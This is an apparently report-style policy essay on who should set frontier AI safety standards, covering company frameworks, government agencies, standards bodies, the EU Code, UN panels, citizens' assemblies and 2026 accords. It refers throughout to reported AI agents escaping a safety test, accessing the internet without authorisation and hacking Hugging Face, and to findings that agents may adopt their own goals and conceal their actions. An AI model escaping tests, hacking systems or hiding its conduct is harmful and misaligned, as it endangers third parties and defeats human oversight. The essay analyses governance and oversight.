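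Any such limit that blocks attackers can also block people who need to examine an attack, as the Hugging Face incident shows. The company turned to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines after American tools refused to help with its defence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). His company's business depends on open models, but the attack did come from a closed developer.

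Moonshot likewise argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Outside researchers can study an open model in full, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company. A Stanford brief, which VentureBeat reported on, found little evidence that open weights added much risk beyond what people could already do without them. But the brief appeared when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and models have since become far better at hacking.

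These benefits are a strong reason to reject a general ban on open weights. They are a weaker reason to publish the few models that fail a test for weapons or large-scale attacks, because the developer can give vetted defenders access without publishing the weights. Vetting has to be quick, though. Hugging Face needed help during the attack, but OpenAI accepted the company into its programme for trusted defenders only afterwards.

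## Governments, companies and standards bodies as authors

OpenAI wrote its rules on monitoring test runs after its own agents had broken into another company, and it can change them without asking anyone. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, but it relied on outside experts to work out what the Act requires of a frontier model. Companies know most about the systems and governments can bind companies, so a good minimum standard usually needs both. Standards can also come from formal standards bodies, which are open to more people but much slower.

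### Companies

A company's frontier safety framework usually starts with a list of dangers. For each one, staff describe how a model could cause harm, set capability thresholds and attach safeguards to them. Senior managers approve the document, and the company applies it to each new model. When part of it turns out to be wrong, the same people rewrite it. The advantage is that they can study a model months before anyone outside the company has seen it.

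The frameworks vary a great deal. In the first set, which Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta covered cyberattacks and biological risks, while the chipmaker NVIDIA added manipulation and large-scale discrimination. OpenAI described its tiers in words, with phrases such as "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". xAI used scores on public benchmarks, which outsiders can check but a developer can train for. At the highest tier, OpenAI would halt further development, whereas the Korean company Naver promised only that it would not deploy the system. None of the frameworks gave much attention to unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent.

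*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives twelve companies a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%. Low scores are to be expected when companies are measured against nuclear power and aviation. But a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%, so not knowing what to do explains only part of the shortfall. The gap between the median and this best-peer score is widest in risk governance, at 20% against 75%. Appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what the companies' documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that in practice.

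The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also looks at conduct. In July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous. It also says that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, so the grades deserve some caution, but anyone can compare the old and new promises in the companies' texts.

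A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept their earlier promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This pattern is worrying because outsiders can look for a watermark but can't see how a company guards its servers. Without standardised external audits, the public mostly has to rely on companies' own accounts of the less visible measures.

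Even the written promises are hard to follow over time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. The companies published some account of what had changed for eight of the revisions, but those accounts left out 30% of the 392 material changes and mentioned only the general subject of another 34%. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The new version compares the pace only with "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

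Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes. The frameworks have therefore gained commitments while many existing ones weakened. In the accounts, 70% of weakenings were not clearly identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and had no second human coder. The models' classifications often differed on whether a change had been announced fully or only in part, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

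Some of this would be easy to fix. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and justify the change, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog. A company can satisfy both with a few general sentences. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic already does this for most revisions of its policy, but didn't for the largest one, in February 2026.

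*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies a deeper problem: companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. A marked-up copy would help outsiders notice when a company lowers its standard, but would not stop it from doing so.

### Governments

A legislature usually passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the details, consult the people affected and revise the rule later. The agency will struggle if it has nobody who understands frontier models. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

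Britain has gone further than most in building that expertise. UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies, which know things about real attackers that a company may not. But it is a research body and does not write binding rules. It also needs companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, which could make it reluctant to antagonise them.

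Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that industry groups were supportive. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre.

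By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. One director had lasted only days and the next had resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who say that staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it influence and money. The halt in publication alone is enough to weaken the centre as an author of standards, because developers and foreign governments can't use unpublished findings.

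The Trump administration has also written a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but as of August had no plans to publish it. A presidential order of June 2026 allows the tests that determine which models are covered to be classified, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, citing one source, that only a handful of companies attended the briefing and that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval.

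The case for keeping test questions about weapons secret doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. A government can still publish the definition of a covered model, the pass mark and the right of appeal. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to do the work for similar reasons.

China ties permission to operate to its technical standards. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft of what the assessment should cover that October and the final version in February 2024. The government made this a national standard in April 2025, effective that November. Its code, GB/T, marks it as recommended, but a company that ignores it risks being refused registration. China also has compulsory standards, coded GB,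 including one on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

The 2024 document is unusually specific. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of questions from a separate bank of at least 500 that it should not answer. Thresholds like these are possible because the harm is an unacceptable answer, which a tester can read and count. They would be far too lenient for questions about weapons, where answering one in 20 could be enough to cause harm. The first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", so other countries would have little reason to copy the list.

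China's guidance on more extreme dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025, is not binding. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, and thought the grades it gave them mostly reflected Chinese regulation. When companies leave safety standards to the state, as these do, nobody sets standards for dangers the state has not yet addressed.

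### Standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee whose members are national standards bodies. A member proposes a project, experts draft the standard, and the members comment and vote. Approval requires two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process also aims for consensus, which means that no important interest still opposes the standard on a substantial point, even if support isn't unanimous. The need for consensus makes the standard widely acceptable, but it also gives a well-organised minority a good chance of removing a demanding clause.

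ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is typical of what standards bodies produce. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving how it manages AI, and an auditor can certify that the organisation does so. The certificate covers these procedures and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

European standards can carry more legal weight. When the European Commission approves a "harmonised" standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked it for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, by the end of April 2025. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so the experts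 began writing the standards before the law's text was final.

The committee missed the deadline. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first of the set to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025. During enquiry, national bodies collect comments and vote, and the committee must answer the comments before a final text can be published. Also in October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including skipping the last formal vote when a draft receives a favourable vote at enquiry. In November the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that depended on the standards.

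Even on that revised plan, the work would take about three and a half years from the Commission's request. In a similar period, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's speed has drawbacks too, as the unannounced changes show, but a process as slow as JTC 21's can't set capability thresholds for models that are replaced within months. JTC 21's standards are meant for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for frontier models as such.

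In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies have an obvious reason to pay for the hundreds of hours that drafting takes, and few charities can afford to.

Standards bodies defend the system by saying that members speak for national delegations, which collect views at home, and that the national bodies hold the votes. EU law also requires them to make room for consumers, trade unions and small firms, and provides some public money for it. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that companies can outvote everyone else. It is less convincing about the drafting, where someone who brings a finished paragraph every week has far more influence than a delegate who votes a year later. Counting members can't show how often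 companies used that advantage to weaken a text. Excluding companies would be unwise, since they employ many of the people who know whether a requirement can work.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

With no harmonised standard for frontier models expected soon, the AI Act provided for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, other businesses, academics, campaigners and officials, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

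The chairs controlled the drafting, which is the main difference from a standards committee. They published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March, and participants sent written comments and discussed each draft in meetings. The chairs could accept or reject objections, and could go ahead while participants still disagreed. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but less than ten months after the start.

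The drafts at first would have required every signatory to examine the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and civil society groups protested that fundamental rights had become optional. The safety and security chapter had 16 commitments in the third draft and ten in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access, including separate workshops with the chairs. There was a practical reason to meet developers, who would have to carry out the measures and knew which were feasible, but the meetings also gave them more chances than anyone else to argue for a lighter text. Nobody can tell from the drafts alone which changes came from evidence and which from pressure, and publishing notes of every meeting would have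 helped.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A year later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Mistral was not necessarily in breach, because the Code mainly requires companies to give their framework to the AI Office, so signing does not guarantee that the public can read it.

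On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Signatories can therefore use the Code to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard replaces it. Meta has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. The Act also allows the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU, which would make it much more like an ordinary regulation.

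### Which author for which task

| Author | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Highest on their own models | None | Weeks to months | Low; they answer to owners |
| Governments | Uneven; strong on security where agencies have skilled staff | High in principle, though politicians and lobbyists can interfere | Months for an order, years for a law | Highest in a democracy with published rules |
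| Standards bodies | Broad, strongest on management and security | Mixed; company staff do much of the drafting | Years | Moderate; open procedures, unequal participation |
| Independent chairs, as for the EU Code | High, but dependent on what companies tell them | Fairly high | Under a year | Moderate; a public mandate, but unelected authors |

Governments should decide how much risk is tolerable. That decision involves weighing some people's lives against other people's benefits, as British ministers did over Canvey Island, and a company that profits from a release is badly placed to do that for the people it puts at risk. It also makes sense for governments to write the tests that depend on secret intelligence.

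Companies are better suited to proposing threats, tests and safeguards, because they see new AI abilities first and can try out a measure before it becomes compulsory. They should not make the final decision on whether their own measures are enough. Standards bodies can then take over subjects that no longer change quickly, such as vocabulary, log formats, the handling of passwords and encryption keys, and the qualifications of auditors. A group with independent chairs is a good fit when a regulator needs a detailed text within a year and the science is still changing.

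All of these groups could work on OpenAI's rule that responders pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI devised the rule and can measure how often it interrupts harmless work. Independent experts could compare those records with other developers' and decide whether 30 minutes is too long when thousands of agents are working. A regulator could then make the limit binding, and a standards committee could agree over the next few years on what an alert log must contain.

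## What scientists and the public contribute

Scientists have sometimes written safety rules for their own field before any government did. The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms and copying them in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone some of these experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

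They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while high-risk ones needed an isolated laboratory. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments altogether, including some with genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

The agreement was not binding until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned it into guidelines. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants, but companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore them. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared.

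Nobody at Asilomar represented the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers invited a few lawyers and let journalists attend, but they kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, paused the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents, most of them not scientists, for advice. After months of hearings the board recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter conditions than NIH's, and the city made those conditions law in February 1977.

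AI developers' capability thresholds also match precautions to danger. The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because frontier developers raise their own money and no agency has the leverage over them that NIH had over biologists. Pausing is also riskier for a company, which may lose its customers, than it was for a biologist, who lost some months of work. Asilomar owes its good reputation partly to luck, since the danger turned out to be small and nobody knows whether the agreement would have contained a serious one. Participants at a 2017 AI conference held there by the Future of Life Institute endorsed 23 principles, but no funder or regulator enforced them.

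### Scientific advice today

The closest current equivalent of Asilomar is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The organisers choose whom to invite, and the scientists speak for themselves. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", including registration, disclosure and tripwires.

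The statement does not spell these measures out, but their purpose is fairly clear. Registration would let a government know that a powerful model exists, even if the developer uses it only internally. Disclosure would add details such as the model's abilities and safeguards. A tripwire is a warning sign agreed in advance that triggers a planned response. If the authorities had agreed to treat unauthorised internet access by agents as a tripwire, OpenAI would have had to respond in late May, when a team noticed such access, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

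Developers of models above an early-warning threshold would face heavier duties. They would have to submit a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. The scientists want this case to be a "quantitative analysis" that would convince their peers, but nobody can yet produce one for rare disasters. Their enforcement proposal is more practical. States could refuse market access to developers who do not comply, which would give governments the kind of leverage over companies that NIH had through its grants.

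Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. The 2025 edition had 100 expert authors, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it.

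The United Nations has since created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with shorter briefs, and does not cover military AI.

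| Body | Who chooses the members | What it produces | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | The organisers | Joint statements with proposals | Nobody |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | Reviews of research, without recommendations | Nobody |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | An annual report and briefs | Nobody, though governments discuss the report at a yearly meeting |

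The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote shows wide support, but not from the country where most of the leading developers are based.

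In July 2026 the panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It added that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary from a UN information office, says that more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. A country that copies another's minimum standard therefore usually has no evidence that the standard reduced any harm.

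The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, appeared on 21 September, about two months after the company disclosed the attack. The panel concluded that developers had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

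The panel can work this fast partly because its findings do not need UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. That takes longer and lets them soften the wording, but it also makes it harder for them to dismiss the result later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The AI panel has more freedom than the climate panel, but governments have less of a stake in its conclusions. In the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, they may also decide whether the AI panel continues.

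The panel's independence from industry is also disputed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN resolution requires candidates and members to disclose such interests but does not automatically exclude anyone who has them. Excluding everyone with such interests would be hard in a field where so much money comes from a few companies and their investors, so the public needs to be able to read the disclosures.

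These bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the IDAIS statement. Similar warnings from these bodies are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from unconnected groups.

### Asking the public

Scientific bodies can estimate a danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should accept. Governments and companies can ask the public in several ways. A consultation invites comments and mostly attracts people who already have an interest in the subject. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller. Its members, chosen by lot to resemble the population, meet for several days and write recommendations.

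In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about equally capable. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use, and later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

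Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed chatbots in small online groups and questioned experts. They generally accepted chatbots that behave like people or remember past conversations, as long as users know that they do. The results were non-binding advice to Meta and placed no requirements on other developers.

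Belgium held a citizens' assembly during its EU presidency. Sixty residents drawn by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote messages for European leaders. The European Parliament had already approved the AI Act in March, so the assembly could not influence the main text and could at most inform later policy.

Ireland shows how an assembly can have more effect. Its parliament agreed in advance to consider the recommendations of an assembly of 99 citizens on abortion and other subjects, and the government promised to respond to each one. The assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. No AI exercise described here came with a comparable promise.

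Ordinary polls survey people who have not spent a weekend studying the subject. In a survey published on 8 October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties' supporters, and 8% said too slowly. This is strong evidence that American politicians could support stricter rules without losing most voters. It gives little help in choosing the rules, because respondents may have had different concerns in mind, such as jobs or weapons, and did not have to say what they would give up for a slower pace.

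### People with little say

Random selection can still miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of a country, there is about a 55% chance that a random assembly of 60 has no member from it. A global assembly can miss small countries in the same way. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a random global assembly of 1,000 would have about a 3% chance of including a Barbadian. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but someone then has to decide which groups get them.

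Many governments also have little say. allAfrica (2026), republishing a UN report, quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Even countries that take part may lack the staff to contribute. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

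Native speakers of underrepresented languages can help write tests that show whether a model's safeguards work in those languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's second brief, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that in some of them people can get round the safeguards more easily. An attacker who speaks only English could exploit this by translating a request, so the weakness also endangers people who don't speak these languages. A minimum standard could require safeguard tests in every language in which a developer offers its model.

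Countries can gain this expertise without building frontier models. The panel says they can adapt open models at modest cost, using rented computing and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Local engineers who have done this would be better able to test an imported model, though they would still need access from its developer.

### The Bridgetown summit

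Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She wants a frontier developer to pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wants her government to be able to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency, and would make this a condition of buying the service.

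A cut-off would help if a hospital's own AI system began to misbehave, but it would not stop an agent running on a server in another country. Such an agent could attack a Barbadian bank even if nobody in Barbados had bought anything from its developer. The demand for compensation covers that case better, if a court can reach the developer.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The money and expertise requested in the Call would help poorer countries apply a minimum standard but would not create one, and the organisers had not planned any negotiated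 agreement.

Guterres went further and asked for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support to help every country apply them. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Its contents would therefore become minimum standards only in countries that adopted them in law.

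Guterres's one-year deadline for AI safeguards is less firm than it sounds in the headlines. Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both report the deadline, but allAfrica quotes him asking countries to "begin discussions". He also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

The UN has a suitable procedure. Under the 2025 resolution, the chairs of the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, must consult governments on common priorities for AI governance. Their work will inform a review during the General Assembly session that starts that September. A modest text on shared terms and incident reports seems possible by then. Binding limits on frontier models are much less likely while the United States rejects the UN's role.

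### Who should decide what

A simple arrangement is for scientists to estimate the risk, the public to judge how much is tolerable, and governments to make that judgment binding. Cambridge came close to this when residents heard the experts, weighed the danger and advised a council that could pass a law.

The main difficulty is that estimates already contain judgements about what matters. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists must consider how bad it would be to be wrong when they decide whether evidence is strong enough. In an invented example, regulators test 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A strict pass mark misses 5% of the dangerous models and delays 20% of the harmless ones, while a lenient pass mark misses 40% and delays 2%.

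| Invented example | Dangerous models released, on average | Harmless models delayed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass mark | 0.5 | 18 |
| Lenient pass mark | 4 | 1.8 |

The strict pass mark stops 3.5 more dangerous models and delays 16.2 more harmless ones, or about 4.6 harmless models delayed for each extra dangerous one stopped. Scientists can calculate that ratio, but whether the stricter mark is worthwhile depends on how people value safety and the benefits they would have to wait for. If scientists report only that a model "passed", they make that judgement on everyone's behalf.

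Values also affect which dangers scientists study. The Asilomar organisers, for example, decided part of the outcome by leaving weapons off the agenda. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) therefore recommended involving affected people from the start, while analysts are still choosing their questions, and consulting them again as results come in. This is slower than dividing the work between experts and the public, but it prevents experts from choosing the questions alone.

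It also matters which public judges the risk. American voters might accept a risk because they share in the profits and benefits of AI, while people in Barbados would face much of the same risk and gain less. A national assembly can consent only for its own country. An international minimum standard would have to give some weight to the countries least willing to accept the risk, without giving each of them a veto over every model.

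Officials can also listen to the public but keep all the power to decide, which the American planner Sherry Arnstein called "tokenism" in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The Belgian assembly came too late to influence the AI Act, and Meta was free to ignore its forum. Organisers can steer the result by choosing the speakers and the briefing papers. Deliberative polls reduce this danger by having advisers with opposing views check the papers, but nobody has to act on the results.

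Governments could reduce the problem by consulting before they decide, stating which decision is still open and answering each recommendation in writing. The illustrative clause on biological weapons would be a good subject, because there is no scientific reason to set its limit on help to novices at a factor of two rather than one and a half. Without seeing the secret list of tasks, an assembly could hear how many attacks experts expect, how uncertain they are and how much a stricter limit would hinder medical research. The regulator would then have to adopt the assembly's figure or publish its reasons for choosing another.

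## Texts agreed jointly by governments and companies

Governments and companies also write texts together. A host, usually a president or a ministry, circulates a draft, and advisers argue over the wording until enough leaders are willing to sign. Signing is voluntary, so each strict clause may lose the host a signature, and a phrase such as "where appropriate" often keeps a reluctant company or country on the list. Because no parliament votes on a joint text, it can appear within weeks of a crisis, but it is only a political promise until someone writes it into a law or a contract.

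### What became of the Seoul promises

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more companies joined later. Each company promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that point. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

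In 2025 METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit, so the promise can have prompted at most nine of the other 17 to publish one. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also signed, but as of July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had not found a full framework from either.

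Anyone can check whether the companies published the documents they promised. In Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed the promise to stop, but the institute found that all four had weakened or dropped their own promises to pause. Outsiders can't tell whether any signatory has gone past a point where it should have stopped, because each company judges its own results. The companies promised to explain how outsiders took part in their assessments, if at all.

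### A demand signed only by governments

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. No company signed it, so it is a demand on companies rather than an agreement with them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the first published list of signatories, with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The statement was left open for endorsement, and the list grew to 21 countries a day later and to more than 27 leaders after that.

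The governments first call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The word "mandatory" is odd, because a company can make a test compulsory only for its own staff. Making it compulsory for everyone takes a law, and most of the signatories lead governments that could propose one. The clause is better on access. Under it, evaluators should have enough access "to assess risks", so a company hasn't done enough if its evaluators couldn't assess them.

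The second demand is that governments coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The third is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious idea in any of the year's joint texts, but a government could meet the demand to explore it by attending a single meeting.

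The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nearly all the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Of the signatories, the European Commission probably has the most direct power over those developers, because it enforces the AI Act.

### The White House Accord

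On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and Trump published it on his social network.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The first is internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that makes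 sure these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and oversees the fixes.

The Accord's wording on hacking is its strongest because it names a result. It also applies at all times. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is arguably neither training nor deployment, so a company could claim that the promise to monitor did not apply. It could not claim this about the promise on hacking. But the company promises only controls meant to prevent hacking, so after a break-in it could argue that it had such controls and they failed.

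The weakest words are "as intended", because the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts to leave a test environment, and it does. The auditor would have to report that the control works as intended. The four commitments don't require anyone to assess whether half is enough, and the developer hires the auditing firm. The findings go to the board, and the commitments don't require anyone to publish them.

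The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

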